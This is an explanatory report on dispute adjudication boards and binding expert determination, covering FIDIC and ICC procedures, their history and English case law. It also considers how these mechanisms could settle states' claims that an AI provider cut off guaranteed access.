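# Dispute adjudication boards and expert determination for technical disputes between states

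## What dispute boards and expert determination are

Dispute boards and expert determination are two procedures for settling technical disagreements under a long agreement while the work continues. Most of the experience with them comes from construction. For example, a contractor digging a tunnel may hit broken rock and say that the owner's survey gave no warning of it, while the owner answers that any competent firm would have allowed for it. They disagree about who should pay for the extra steel, but the crews cannot stand idle until a tribunal decides. Arbitration, the usual route to a final ruling in international contracts, often takes years. According to JICA's *Study on the Introduction and Dissemination of DAB/Adjudicators in the Asian Region* (2010), which includes a training course from Japan's development agency, the loser also typically pays most of the winner's costs as well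 as its own.

Delay also favours the owner. *Dispute Boards*, by the construction lawyers Bates and Torres-Fowler, describes the usual pattern. An owner who thinks the contractor has harmed it withholds payment, and the contractor, which finances its work from those payments, has to fund the project itself until the dispute ends. If the sum is large, the contractor and its subcontractors may go out of business before then. The owner has much less reason to hurry because it still has the money.

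### Boards that recommend and boards that bind

A dispute board is a panel of one or three independent people whom the parties appoint under a contract to prevent or decide disputes arising from it. A panel of three often consists of two engineers and a lawyer. Very large projects occasionally use more people. The Hong Kong airport project, worth about $15 billion, had a pool of six, from which the parties chose three according to the expertise that a dispute required.

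Boards differ most in how binding their conclusions are. A review board hears both sides and gives a recommendation, which they may follow or decline. But under the International Chamber of Commerce's *Dispute Board Rules* (2015), which apply to contracts that adopt them, a recommendation becomes final and binding if neither side objects in writing within 30 days. An adjudication board gives a decision that binds both sides from the day they receive it. A party that disagrees has the same 30 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction, which keeps its right to arbitrate, but it must comply in the meantime. If neither side sends a notice, the decision becomes final.

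An adjudication board's decision is the standard example of a provisional binding finding, which binds the parties immediately and stays in force until a settlement or an arbitral award changes it. The rule is "comply now, arbitrate later", or "pay now, argue later" when money is owed. Suppose a board decides that the owner of the tunnel owes $2 million for the steel. The owner pays. If a tribunal puts the figure at $1.2 million two years later, the contractor returns the difference. Under the ICC rules, if the owner refuses to pay, the contractor can take the refusal itself to arbitration without going back to the board, and the owner may not defend itself there by arguing that the board was wrong about the rock.

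The ICC rules also provide for a combined board, which makes recommendations by default but can issue a binding decision on request. If one party asks for a binding decision and the other objects, the board chooses between the two. It must consider how urgent the matter is, whether a binding decision would prevent substantial loss or disruption of the contract, and whether one is needed to preserve evidence.

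These procedures are based on contract. The ICC states that dispute boards are not arbitral tribunals and that their conclusions cannot be enforced like arbitral awards. National courts enforce arbitral awards made in other countries under the New York Convention of 1958, but no such treaty covers board decisions. Bates and Torres-Fowler regard this as possibly the most serious defect of dispute boards, because a determined loser can refuse to comply and force the winner into arbitration anyway.

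The parties appoint a standing board at the start and keep it informed throughout, with progress reports, meetings and, on a building project, regular site visits. They form an ad hoc board only after a dispute has arisen. JICA points out that an ad hoc board cannot help the parties avoid a formal dispute, because it does not exist until they are in one. JICA runs a course that trains people to sit on boards, so it is hardly neutral, but this point follows from the timing alone. According to Bates and Torres-Fowler, parties are also less inclined to take extreme positions before a standing board, whose members know the project and will see them again next quarter. The parties must pay a standing board's fees and travel even when nothing goes wrong, so it may not be worth the expense on a quiet project.

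### Expert determination and arbitration

In expert determination, the parties agree to put a defined question to a specialist and to be bound by the answer. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that runs such proceedings, says in *What is Expert Determination?* that there can be more than one expert and that the result is binding unless the parties have agreed otherwise. WIPO's *Why Expert Determination in Intellectual Property?* lists typical uses, including valuing a patent, setting a royalty rate, interpreting the claims of a patent and deciding how far a licence extends. The last two are questions about what a text means, which a lawyer would call legal, so ordinary commercial use of the procedure already doesn't clearly separate technical questions from legal ones.

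Arbitration covers the whole dispute, both law and fact. The parties submit it to one or more arbitrators, and WIPO's *Alternative Dispute Resolution* describes their award as binding and final. The table compares the procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | Speed | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board | Panel of one or three, often mostly engineers | 90 days under the ICC rules | None, unless both sides let the time for objection pass |
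| Adjudication board | The same kind of panel | 90 days under the ICC rules | Binding at once; a later award can replace it |
| Expert determination | A specialist appointed for a defined question | Depends on the parties' agreement | Normally binding, with very narrow grounds of challenge |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators, hearing law and fact | Often years | Final, and enforceable in national courts |

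The ICC's 90-day period starts on the date the board receives the written statement of case. The board can extend it by up to 20 days without the parties' agreement, or by any length with their agreement.

It is usually hard for a decision to be both fast and final, because a ruling that nobody can reopen should be made carefully. Expert determination achieves both by keeping the question small. An adjudication board can decide quickly because the parties must obey its decision, but a tribunal can still correct it if the board was mistaken. A party will usually have to accept an expert determination even if it is wrong.

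### From the Eisenhower Tunnel to FIDIC

The earliest reported dispute board of any kind was the Joint Consulting Board, which served on the Boundary Dam project in Washington State in the 1960s. Formal dispute boards originated in tunnelling. In 1972 a US national committee on tunnelling sponsored a study of contracting practice around the world. The 1974 report identified disputes and litigation as a major cause of rising construction costs, and dispute boards were one of its proposals.

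According to the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), an association that promotes boards, the first bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel was contracted for $49.6 million and four years, but cost $109 million and took almost six. The state's highways department wrote a review board into the contract for the second bore, which went out to bid in August 1975. This was the first time a formal board had been part of the original contract documents. Its members were two engineers, Al Mathews and Charles McGraw, and a lawyer, Palmer King. The winning bid was $102.8 million and the final cost was about $108 million, including many changes that the owner had requested.

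DRBF counts three disputes before the board, while Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, counts four minor claims, the largest for $550,000. Glover also reports King's guess that litigation would not have settled them before 1985. The board's recommendations were only advisory, but according to Bates and Torres-Fowler the parties accepted every one.

The episode made the reputation of dispute boards, but it calls for some caution. Mathews later helped found DRBF, and Glover was its president when he wrote. More importantly, according to DRBF's own history, the designers of the second bore used what had been learned about the mountain from the first. Better knowledge of the rock would have reduced disputes even without a board.

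Dispute boards were first used internationally in 1980, on the El Cajon hydroelectric dam in Honduras. *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024) traces their wider spread to this project. The World Bank, which was financing part of the dam, insisted on a board. It had reason to worry, because the engineer was Swiss, the contractor was Italian, and the Honduran owner had never managed a project of that size or worked with foreign contractors. Parties to such projects often doubt that the other side's courts are expert or neutral, and a jointly chosen panel avoids this problem.

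Boards then spread in large part through the Bank's lending. The Bank began to use them regularly in January 1995, and its standard bidding document of that year made a three-person board compulsory for contracts above $50 million. The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC, from its French initials), which publishes the most widely used international construction contracts, followed within months. It put a board into its design-build and turnkey conditions in 1995, and a 1996 supplement let users of its main construction contract send disputes to a board instead of to the Engineer.

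The Engineer in these contracts is the professional whom the owner hires to administer the work. Traditionally, the Engineer also ruled on disputes, but by the 1990s many contractors doubted that someone paid by the owner could do so fairly. Sir Vivian Ramsey, in a foreword to the survey by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, gives this perceived loss of independence as one reason boards arose. FIDIC also departed from American practice by using adjudication boards, which had the power to bind the parties.

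Dispute boards have since spread beyond construction. The ICC mentions boards in research and development, intellectual property and production-sharing agreements, and Nazzini and Macedo Moreira add software and information technology. Such boards are still few, and Glover notes only a handful of IT projects among the 4,019 boards in their survey.

### AI access guarantees and cutoff claims

None of these projects concerned a state's access to artificial intelligence, so what this report says about AI is analysis, not reported practice. An AI access guarantee, as the term is used here, is a promise to a state that it can keep using advanced AI systems that someone else controls. The guarantee might cover service, where the state's ministries and firms send requests to models running in the provider's data centres. It might cover computing capacity, a reserved share of the chips on which such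 models run. Or it might cover the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that allow anyone with suitable hardware and software to run the model. A custodian, a neutral body that both sides trust, would then hold a copy of the weights and release it when an agreed trigger occurred. A custodian could also control computing capacity on the same terms.

A cutoff claim is the state's claim that the provider has ended or reduced the promised access in a way that triggers a remedy under the agreement. The provider will often have an answer, for example that the service was down for repairs, that it suspended some accounts after finding misuse, or that every customer had slower responses that week. Much of this is factual, and a competent engineer with the right logs could settle it fairly quickly.

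The state's position resembles that of the unpaid contractor. If its hospitals or tax office depend on the service, it loses something every day, while the provider loses little by waiting. An award three years later might restore access to a model that nobody uses any more. The provider also has an interest in a quick and independent answer, because the alternative might be a custodian that acts on the state's word alone. Unlike a construction overpayment, which the owner can recover, a transfer of model weights may be impossible to undo, because nobody can be certain that the state has returned or deleted every copy.

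### Why states have to agree first

An international court can rule on a dispute between states only if both have consented, whereas a company that breaks a contract can usually be sued without its consent. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, cannot take up a case on its own initiative, and the ICJ's *The Court at a glance* explains that the states involved must have accepted its jurisdiction. They can accept it after a dispute has begun, by a special agreement to submit the dispute to the Court. According to a speech by a former president of the Court, published by the Council of Europe, about 15 percent of the contentious cases submitted up to then came through such agreements. A provider accused of cutting off a customer would have little reason to sign one. The guarantee would therefore have to include consent to a technical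 panel from the beginning, much as India and Pakistan agreed in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 that a Neutral Expert could decide listed engineering questions.

States' consent gives a panel authority to rule, but no officer enforces the ruling. Judgments of the International Court of Justice are final and cannot be appealed, yet if a state ignores one, the other side's recourse is to the UN Security Council, according to vLex's *The International Court of Justice*. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a measure there. Still, the same text, written when the Court had delivered 79 judgments, counted compliance problems in only about five. But those cases involved states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some form, and the count is weak evidence of how a government would treat an order to hand over a technology it regards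 as strategic.

A dispute board cannot use force and depends on prior agreement, so in that respect it suits states better than a court would. When the other party ignores a decision, a contractor can, as a last resort, turn it into an arbitral award and take the award to a national court with power to seize assets. States have no such last resort, so most of the pressure to comply would have to come from the agreement itself, which could, for instance, give a custodian standing instructions to act on the panel's finding.

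## How a standing board is appointed and reaches a decision

A dispute board has only the powers that the parties gave it in their contract, so a party that wants to avoid a ruling will look for gaps in the wording. FIDIC has revised its wording several times, partly to close such gaps. In its 2017 contracts, it renamed the Dispute Adjudication Board (DAB) of the 1999 editions the Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board (DAAB) and set out the board's work in clause 21. The law firm Pinsent Masons interprets the new name to mean that FIDIC wanted boards to prevent disputes as well as decide them. According to training slides from Development Asia, a knowledge platform of the Asian Development Bank, all three of FIDIC's main contracts provided for a standing board from the outset in 2017, up from one in 1999.

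### Appointment and fees

The parties have 28 days to appoint the board jointly after the contractor receives the letter of acceptance, in which the owner tells the winning bidder that it has the job, unless the contract sets a different period. i-law's *FIDIC Red Book*, a commentary on the contract for works that the owner designs, sets out this rule. The board has three members by default, according to the arbitration firm Aceris Law, though the parties can agree on one. For a board of three, each party proposes one member for the other's approval, and the parties then agree on a third, who chairs.

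Four weeks is a short time to find three people who suit both sides and are free for several years. DRBF advises parties to start looking before the tender and continue during it. Parties can also allow more time, as Malawi's Ministry of Irrigation and Water Development did for two World Bank-financed canals. Its *Conditions of Contract and Contract Forms* (2020) allowed 42 days from the signing of the contract agreement, which could come 28 days after the letter of acceptance, so the board might not be appointed until 70 days after that letter. The ministry named three candidates in advance and left the contractor to propose three more. The works were to take 1,089 days, so a board appointed that late would still be in place for most of the project.

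Each member signs an agreement with both the owner and the contractor that sets the member's duties and pay. The owner and contractor each pay half the cost. Members receive a monthly fee for keeping up with the project and a daily fee for visits, hearings and writing decisions. Under the ICC's rules, the monthly fee is three times the daily fee unless the members' agreements provide otherwise. For example, if the daily fee were $3,000, a board of three would cost $27,000 a month, or $324,000 a year, before any daily fees. According to the Development Asia slides, JICA and the World Bank finance the owner's half on their projects, so an owner who borrows from them has little basis for refusing a board on grounds of cost.

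### Visits, informal help and independence

Where site visits are relevant, the ICC requires at least three a year unless the parties and the board agree otherwise. The World Bank describes boards that visit the site every quarter, and also uses them in its measures against sexual exploitation and harassment by contractors' staff. A contractor that fails to meet its obligations under those measures is barred from Bank-financed contracts for two years. FIDIC (2022) tightened its rules on visits in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2023. The introductory meeting can be online, but regular meetings must be face to face and site visits in person, unless the parties and the board agree that exceptional circumstances make an online session prudent.

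Suppose the board for the tunnel visits in March and sees the broken rock, which the contractor covers with concrete by June. When the parties argue in September about how bad the rock was, the board members can draw on what they saw. A tribunal that forms two years later has to rely on photographs, site records and the experts whom each side pays to interpret them. The board members have also read the progress reports as the work proceeded, and without that background a decision within twelve weeks would often be unrealistic.

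Regular visits also let a board step in before anyone has made a formal claim. Under FIDIC's clause, the parties can jointly ask the board to discuss a problem with them informally, and the board can invite them to do so. According to the ICC, members who foresee a problem can raise it with the parties, help to define it and suggest how to deal with it. Once there is a disagreement, and if both parties agree, the members can also give informal views in conversation or in a written note, and meet each party separately.

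Informal assistance can compromise the board's independence. An engineer who told both sides in May that a claim looked weak may have to rule on the same claim in August. Under the ICC's rules, the board is not bound by its earlier views and must ignore any information that was not available to both parties. These rules are hard to follow because members cannot simply forget what they heard in private. The ICC also forbids informal conversations and separate meetings on the issues in a formal referral while it is under way, which prevents new problems but does not address what members heard earlier.

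The parties may also pay the members for years. Under the ICC's rules, the parties can dismiss a member at any time without giving a reason, but only if both agree and they pay three more months of the monthly fee. A member who wants to stay therefore has little reason to favour one side, but perhaps some reason to give each side part of what it wants.

FIDIC tries to keep members independent of the parties. They may not have a financial interest in the project, accept gifts from either side or, unless everyone agrees, discuss future work with the owner or the contractor. They must also disclose past relationships with either side's staff, including any from service on another project's board. The original 2017 text excluded anyone who had worked for either party in the previous ten years. FIDIC has since cut this to five years and allowed more recent work if the member disclosed it in writing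 before signing. The change may be due to the small pool of experienced candidates, but it weakens the test.

A party that doubts a member's independence can bring a challenge within 21 days of learning the facts. The ICC has decided such challenges for FIDIC's boards since 2018, and its ruling is final. It charges up to $15,000, including a $5,000 filing fee.

### From referral to decision

A claim under a FIDIC contract normally goes to the Engineer first. The claiming party must submit its full case within 84 days of when it knew or should have known of the event. The Engineer then tries to get the parties to agree and, if they don't, makes a determination. There is a dispute for the board to decide only if a party objects to the determination. The board then has twelve weeks to decide, so even if the Engineer answered on the day a claimant submitted its case, the decision could still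 come five and a half months after the crews hit the rock if the claimant had used all of its time.

FIDIC's 2022 amendments allow some urgent cases to go straight to the board. A contractor can do this if it asks for the interest due on a late payment and does not receive it within 28 days. Either party can also do this if they disagree about whether one of them was entitled to give notice of termination.

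The board's time starts when the chair receives the written referral. *Chern on Dispute Boards* puts the limit for a decision at 84 days, or another period that the board proposes and both parties accept. The decision must give reasons and binds the parties at once. A party that disagrees has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction. A pause follows for the parties to try to settle, which FIDIC cut from 56 days in the 1999 contracts to 28 in 2017. FIDIC has issued three sets of amendments since then, but none changes these periods. The table shows the timing if everyone takes the full time allowed, and includes the ICC's rules for comparison.

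| Days after the referral | FIDIC 2017 | FIDIC 1999 | ICC 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board gives its decision | 84 | 84 | 90 |
| Last day for a notice of dissatisfaction | 112 | 112 | 120 |
| Arbitration can start | about 140 | about 168 | 120 |

If the chair receives the referral on 1 March, the decision is due by 24 May and the notice by 21 June. Arbitration can then start around 19 July under the 2017 contract and around 16 August under the 1999 one. The pause for settlement runs from the notice, so a party that objects on the day it receives the decision can start arbitration about four weeks later. The ICC rules have no compulsory pause, so arbitration can follow the notice immediately.

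Under the ICC's rules, for example, the other party has 30 days to respond to the statement of case, and the hearing normally follows within 15 days of the response. The board then has about 45 days left to deliberate and write its decision. Those who appear for each party, including any authorised representatives, must be in charge of carrying out the contract, though advisers may assist them. The board questions the parties directly and can demand documents.

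If the parties ask for informal help during a FIDIC hearing, the board adjourns to give it. If the adjournment lasts more than two days, the time limit for the decision stops running until the hearing resumes.

Under both sets of rules, a three-member board tries to reach a unanimous decision and otherwise decides by majority. If all three members of an ICC board disagree, the president decides alone. FIDIC's boards can ask the dissenting member for a separate report, which goes to the parties. Under FIDIC's rules, the parties have 14 days after the decision to ask for the correction of slips such as arithmetical errors.

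### Choosing among the ICC's board types

A standing FIDIC board always gives binding decisions. The ICC asks parties to choose at the outset between a board that recommends, a board that decides and a combined board, and it favours none. All three provide visits and informal help, so the choice matters only when a party makes a formal referral.

Either party can reject a recommendation, so a recommending board relies on its reputation and the persuasiveness of its reasons. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, they can put any of the board's conclusions before the arbitrators in a later arbitration, including a recommendation that one of them rejected. A party that rejects a well-reasoned recommendation may therefore have to explain to the arbitrators why it did so.

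The winner can rely on a deciding board's decision immediately, but a mistaken decision can also do immediate harm. Parties can arrange for the ICC to check a binding decision before the board signs it. The check normally takes up to 30 days and costs no more than $10,000. The ICC may change only the form of the decision, so it might notice that the board had given no reasons, but it would not correct bad reasons.

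With a combined board, the parties do not have to guess years in advance which disputes will need a binding decision. The referring party must request one in its statement of case, and if the other party objects, they have to argue about whether the decision should be binding as well as about the technical dispute itself. The ICC sets no separate deadline for settling this preliminary question, so a party that wants delay has another point to contest. Parties that already know most of their disputes will be urgent would do better to start with a board that always issues binding decisions.

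### How a party can block the process

FIDIC requires a board's decision before arbitration, unless the governing law conflicts with this. A party that could prevent the board from forming might therefore delay the arbitration too. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Appointing the Dispute Board* (2015) reports that the contractor usually starts the appointment and that some owners do all they can to avoid it. They may refuse to agree on a member or to sign the agreement appointing the member.

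In 1999 FIDIC dealt only with the first tactic. Under Clause 20.3, an outside official appoints the member if the parties cannot agree on one, if either fails to nominate, or if they do not replace a departing member within 42 days. Either party can request the appointment, which is final. But these conditions do not cover a party that accepts a member and then refuses to sign. In two of the contracts, the clause also referred readers to the wrong document for the official's name, and FIDIC had to publish a correction.

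FIDIC added refusal to sign to the list in 2017, but a party could still delay the appointment by haggling over fees. Under the 2022 amendments, if the parties and a prospective member cannot agree on terms within 14 days, either party can apply to the President of FIDIC, who appoints the member and sets the fees. The agreement then counts as signed, even if the reluctant party does not sign it. The President need not choose the person the parties had agreed on, so a party that regrets its choice might still block that person by refusing to sign, but it cannot pick the replacement.

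Parties can agree on a different appointing official. FIDIC recommends its own President and calls itself impartial, but it is a federation of consulting engineers, and owners hire the Engineer from that profession. Parties who are uncomfortable with this can use the ICC's rules instead, which let either party ask the ICC to appoint members once 30 days have passed since the contract was signed or work started, whichever came first. The ICC charges $5,000 for each member and considers nationality, language and experience.

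A party can also try to obstruct a board that is already in place. Staying away achieves little, because an ICC board can proceed without an absent party and decide even if a party has ignored its requests for documents. If a member of a FIDIC board fails to attend, the other two normally carry on. An ICC board is easier to obstruct when a member has to be replaced. Until the new member arrives, the remaining two cannot hold hearings or issue conclusions unless all parties agree, so a reluctant party can temporarily block both after a resignation.

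A party can also stall the board by withholding the members' pay. Chern explains that under the 2017 contracts, a board need not give its decision while a member's invoice is overdue. Under the ICC's rules, the other party can pay the missing share so that the board resumes work, then claim the money back with interest. But that party has to find the money first, which may be difficult for a contractor already short of cash.

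Finally, the board's term may run out. Under DRBF guidance, a board should generally serve until the final payment or the final certificate, whichever is later, but a defect or an unpaid bill may appear later still. If no board is in place and none is being formed, FIDIC lets either party take the dispute directly to arbitration. The ICC does the same once the parties have disbanded their board.

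The right to go directly to arbitration keeps an obstructive party from blocking every route, but it is a poor substitute for a board because the contractor has no provisionally binding finding to rely on while the case runs. A contractor who needs to be paid soon will therefore usually do better to ask the President of FIDIC to appoint a board, even if that takes some weeks.

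## Binding expert determination and its limits

Expert determination has no second stage like the arbitration that can follow a dispute board's decision, so the parties need to choose carefully which questions to send to an expert. *Expert Determination in Commercial Contracts* (Jones, 2023) gives the rent under a lease, the price of shares and the price of extra construction work as typical questions. *You do the maths* (Haynes Boone, 2026), a law firm article, adds whether goods meet a specification, what a stake in an oil field is worth and how far the price in an energy contract should change.

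### How parties set up the procedure

The parties have to write the question, choose an expert or a body that will choose one, say what material the expert must use, and agree that the answer binds them. The settlement behind the Court of Appeal's *Begum v Hossain & Anor* (2015) is a simple example. Two restaurant owners had fallen out, and one agreed to buy the other's half of the company. They asked a named valuer for the fair value of the shares on 26 March 2010. He would have all the company's books, including handwritten notes of takings, and each side could make written submissions and answer the other's. His valuation would be final, and he was not to give reasons.

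Parties who sign a contract years before any dispute often cannot name an expert, so they name an appointing body. The partnership agreement in the Court of Appeal case *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011) required the expert to be a partner in an international accounting firm, chosen by the president of the accountants' institute if the parties could not agree within seven days. A party can still stall by rejecting the expert's terms of engagement, much as some owners refuse to sign a board member's agreement. In *Cream Holdings v Davenport*, the Court of Appeal held that a party must accept terms that are reasonable and consistent with the contract (discussed in Freedman and Harris, *Avoiding expert disputes*, 2012).

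English law, the source of the leading cases, has no procedural code for expert determination. Unless the contract sets a procedure, the expert decides how to proceed, and the courts rarely intervene over conduct that might count as unfair in an arbitration. A party that wants a hearing, or a chance to answer the other side's evidence, should therefore write it into the contract.

Parties can also adopt an institution's rules. WIPO's rules make the expert's findings binding by default, but the ICC's rules for expert proceedings, in force since 2015, make them binding only if the parties have agreed to this. Parties who adopt the ICC's rules without adding that agreement will get an opinion that either of them can ignore. Both institutions can appoint the expert if the parties cannot agree on one.

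### Mistakes and departures from instructions

The courts treat expert determination as a matter of contract. In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), Lord Denning said that if a valuer acts honestly and in good faith, the parties must accept the valuation even if it is mistaken, because they agreed to do so. Fraud or collusion would release them. *Legal Briefing* (2025), from the construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, adds bias and material failure to follow the contract's procedure as grounds for release.

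In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services Limited plc* (1989), the Court of Appeal applied this approach to a company sale. The price depended partly on the amount of certain sales, and if the two sides' accountants could not agree on that amount, independent accountants would decide it. According to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, a summary for surveyors, the independent accountants gave a figure without reasons, and a party complained that they had left out some transactions. The court asked first what the parties had referred to the experts, and then what kind of mistake, if any, the experts had made. A determination would not bind the parties if the expert had departed materially from the instructions, for example by valuing shares in the wrong company. The court held that the figure was binding because the accountants had done what the parties asked.

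A later judge made the same point by saying that an expert's mistaken answer still binds the parties if it addresses the right question, but an answer to the wrong question has no effect.

The Court of Appeal took a strict view of departures in *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001). The contract was for a cargo of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, with a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre, to be measured by a test called D1298. The inspectors at Antwerp used another test, D4052, and found a density of 0.8750, just within the limit. According to *Cargo Quality* (2002), by the shipping insurer Steamship Mutual, both sides accepted that D4052 was more modern and more accurate, and that the samples would have passed under D1298 too. The court nevertheless held that the result did not bind the buyers, because they had agreed to accept the result of a different test.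 If a departure is material, its effect on the result does not matter. The court made an exception only for a trivial departure that could make no difference to either party.

If courts asked whether a departure had changed the result, they would often have to hear the scientific dispute that the parties had wanted to keep out of court. The rule avoids this, though it may seem perverse that the sellers lost the protection of a better test that gave the same answer. The rule also makes it risky to name a method in an agreement that will last for decades. Parties can avoid this risk by allowing the expert to use a newer method that meets stated standards of accuracy.

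The same problem can arise with software. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes an agreement under which several companies recalculated their shares of an oil field three times over its life. In the second round, Enterprise Oil objected that the expert had mapped the seabed with a computer package other than the one the contract required. The judge held that a party could reject a determination if the expert had departed materially from his instructions, and the court in *Veba* approved that reasoning.

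In the restaurant case, the valuer relied on the accounts that the company had used for its tax returns. One owner's accountant had compared them with the handwritten records of takings and concluded that the accounts understated sales considerably. The valuer said that checking this was a job for a forensic accountant and disregarded the handwritten records, although the settlement allowed him to hire an accountant. The Court of Appeal set his valuation aside in July 2015, four years after he gave it. The court would not have interfered if he had given the records little weight, but he could not ignore them, because the parties had told him to consider them.

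The valuer gave a full report although the parties had told him not to give reasons, and the report showed that he had misunderstood his task. The accountants in *Jones* gave no reasons, which made their figure much harder to attack. Requiring reasons in the contract therefore makes a determination somewhat less final, though two governments would probably find it hard to accept an important finding without reasons.

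### Manifest error

Many parties make the determination binding except in the case of "manifest error", so that they do not have to accept an obvious blunder. In *Veba*, the Court of Appeal described manifest error as a blunder so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that there could be no difference of opinion about it. The exception is narrow, but *Manifesting grounds for challenge* (2026), an article from the barristers' chambers 3VB, calls it a frequent source of litigation.

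A recent example concerned the London Stadium, which the owner of West Ham United football club leases from a public body. If the club's main shareholders sold their interests at a profit, the club's owner had to pay the public body a share. The club's owner calculated this share as about £2.5 million, and the expert, a senior barrister, calculated it as about £6.1 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Public body wins Court of Appeal dispute over expert determination*. The High Court found two manifest errors in the expert's determination and held that it was not binding. In February 2026, three Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision.

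Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* sets out the appeal court's test for manifest error. A court may first ask whether the expert made a mistake, and then whether a limited investigation shows it to be so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree. The same test applies when the expert interprets the contract. McIntosh (2026), in *Court Of Appeal Finds Expert's Determination Was Not Manifestly In Error*, notes that the judges said they might have preferred the club owner's interpretation if they had been deciding the question themselves. But the expert's interpretation was arguable, so it was not manifestly wrong.

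The club's owner also argued that the parties had expected the expert to apply their formula correctly, so a wrong application could not bind them. The court rejected this argument because a mistake is not the same as a departure from instructions. A losing party has good reason to present a mistake as a departure, because it then has to show only that the departure was material, not that the mistake was manifest.

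The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *WH Holding Ltd (claimant/respondent) v London Stadium LLP* (2025) records that the expert gave his determination on 12 February 2023. The parties spent three years disputing whether it was final. One judge thought the errors were obvious and three did not, which is awkward for a test that depends on there being no room for disagreement. Because judges can differ in this way, a party with millions at stake may well think a court challenge is worth trying.

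### Who decides how far the expert's authority goes

In the Barclays case, the bank had invested £250 million in two hedge funds and joined the partnership that managed their investments. After Barclays withdrew the money, the partnership claimed that the bank's profits on it should be included in the profits that the partners shared. Under the agreement, an accountant could decide disputes about the amount of a profit allocation and about his own jurisdiction, and his decision would be final.

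The Court of Appeal held that a court always makes the final decision on an expert's jurisdiction, regardless of the contract's terms. It then held that the accountant had no jurisdiction, because the clause applied only after the managing partner had allocated the profits, and he had not done so.

The court also refused to interpret the clause generously. English judges presume that parties who choose arbitration want one tribunal to decide all their disputes, whereas those who choose expert determination usually want to send some disputes to the expert and the rest to a court. The judge therefore simply has to work out whether a dispute belongs with the expert or the court.

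A party can ask the court to rule on jurisdiction before the expert begins, as Barclays did. The judges thought it would be wasteful for an expert to complete a determination that he had no authority to make. But if both sides accept the expert's jurisdiction and disagree only about the principles he should apply, a court will often wait for his decision, because he may apply the right ones.

States have no ordinary court to make the final decision on whether experts exceeded their authority, so their agreement has to name a body that will. Otherwise, a losing state can claim that the experts did so without anyone ruling on the claim. The claim may be true. A tribunal found that the experts who drew the boundary of Abyei, in Sudan, had partly exceeded their authority.

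### Technical and legal questions

Suppose a contractor promises that a 400-megawatt power plant will reach 95 percent of its rated output, or 380 megawatts. An engineer runs the agreed test and measures 372. The engineer can determine from the measurement alone that the plant has failed, provided the contract specifies details such as the length of the test, the air temperature and whether to subtract the power the plant itself uses.

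Suppose the contract excuses a shortfall caused by the owner's fuel. The engineer calculates that damp coal from the owner reduced the plant's output by 10 megawatts. With dry coal, the plant would have reached 382 megawatts, or 95.5 percent, and passed. That calculation is still an engineering matter. But the contractor inspected and accepted the coal, and the owner says that accepted coal is no longer an excuse. No measurement can settle this, so an expert who is asked whether the shortfall was "excused" has to interpret the contract. India and Pakistan have argued over a similar line between technical and legal questions in their dispute about the Kishenganga and Ratle hydroelectric plants.

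In a 1990s telecommunications case, Lord Justice Hoffmann distinguished between ambiguous words and imprecise ones. If a contract excuses a shortfall when the coal was "substantially" damp, the parties have probably left it to the engineer acting as expert to judge how damp the coal must be. But if they disagree about whether "the owner's fuel" includes coal that the contractor has accepted, the words have one correct meaning, which a court can determine. An expert who acts on the wrong meaning exceeds the authority the parties gave him.

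It is less clear whether a party can challenge an expert's mistake on a pure point of law. In the Barclays case, Lord Neuberger saw a powerful argument that it could, unless the contract indicated otherwise. He doubted that parties would want an accountant or surveyor to settle a legal point with no recourse to a court, when even arbitration allows limited appeals on law. Lord Justice Thomas saw force in this but left the question open because the case did not require an answer. The parties can settle it themselves by giving the expert express power to interpret the contract. In the London Stadium case, the parties had referred a disputed calculation that depended on interpretation to a barrister acting as expert, and the barrister's interpretation stood because it was not manifestly wrong.

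Lord Neuberger also suggested that an expert who has to decide a disputed point of law should say what the result would have been if the point had gone the other way. The engineer could report that the plant failed at 93 percent, but would pass at 95.5 percent if the contract excuses the damp coal. A court or tribunal would then only have to decide whether the contract does so, without repeating the test. For a technical panel that has to work quickly, this seems better than refusing every question with a legal element or deciding all of them with final effect.

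### A "conclusive" certificate that was only provisional

The word "conclusive" does not always rule out a later challenge, as the UK Supreme Court's *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings Ltd v Blacks Outdoor Retail Ltd* (2023) showed. Blacks rented a shop in Liverpool, and its landlord certified each year how much Blacks owed for the upkeep of the building. The leases made the certificate conclusive as to the amount payable, except in cases of manifest error, mathematical error or fraud. Blacks refused to pay two years' charges, totalling £407,842.77, saying that the landlord had charged for unnecessary work and for items the leases did not cover.

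The judges held, by four to one, that Blacks had to pay the certified sum immediately but could then sue to recover anything it had not really owed. They rejected both the landlord's argument that the certificate settled what Blacks owed and Blacks' argument that it settled only what the landlord had spent. The ruling protected the landlord's cash flow and still gave a purpose to the tenant's right under the leases to inspect invoices for a year. The majority also thought that the parties would have needed clearer words to make the landlord the final judge of its own claim.

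Lord Briggs dissented. He thought the wording could not support the majority's reading. He also thought a landlord might sensibly insist on limiting challenges, because disputes over these charges are often complex and costly. Stephenson Harwood's *When conclusive isn't quite conclusive* quotes his warning that courts must choose between available meanings and may not repair the parties' bargain.

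The case shows that a certificate can have the same provisional force as a dispute board's decision even when no board exists, though the parties went through four levels of court to learn this. It does not weaken the finality of an independent expert's decision, because, as Pinsent Masons stresses, the landlord had issued the certificate itself. A contract meant to give a certificate provisional force should state that the party must comply at once and which tribunal can reopen the matter later.

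### Enforcement and comparison

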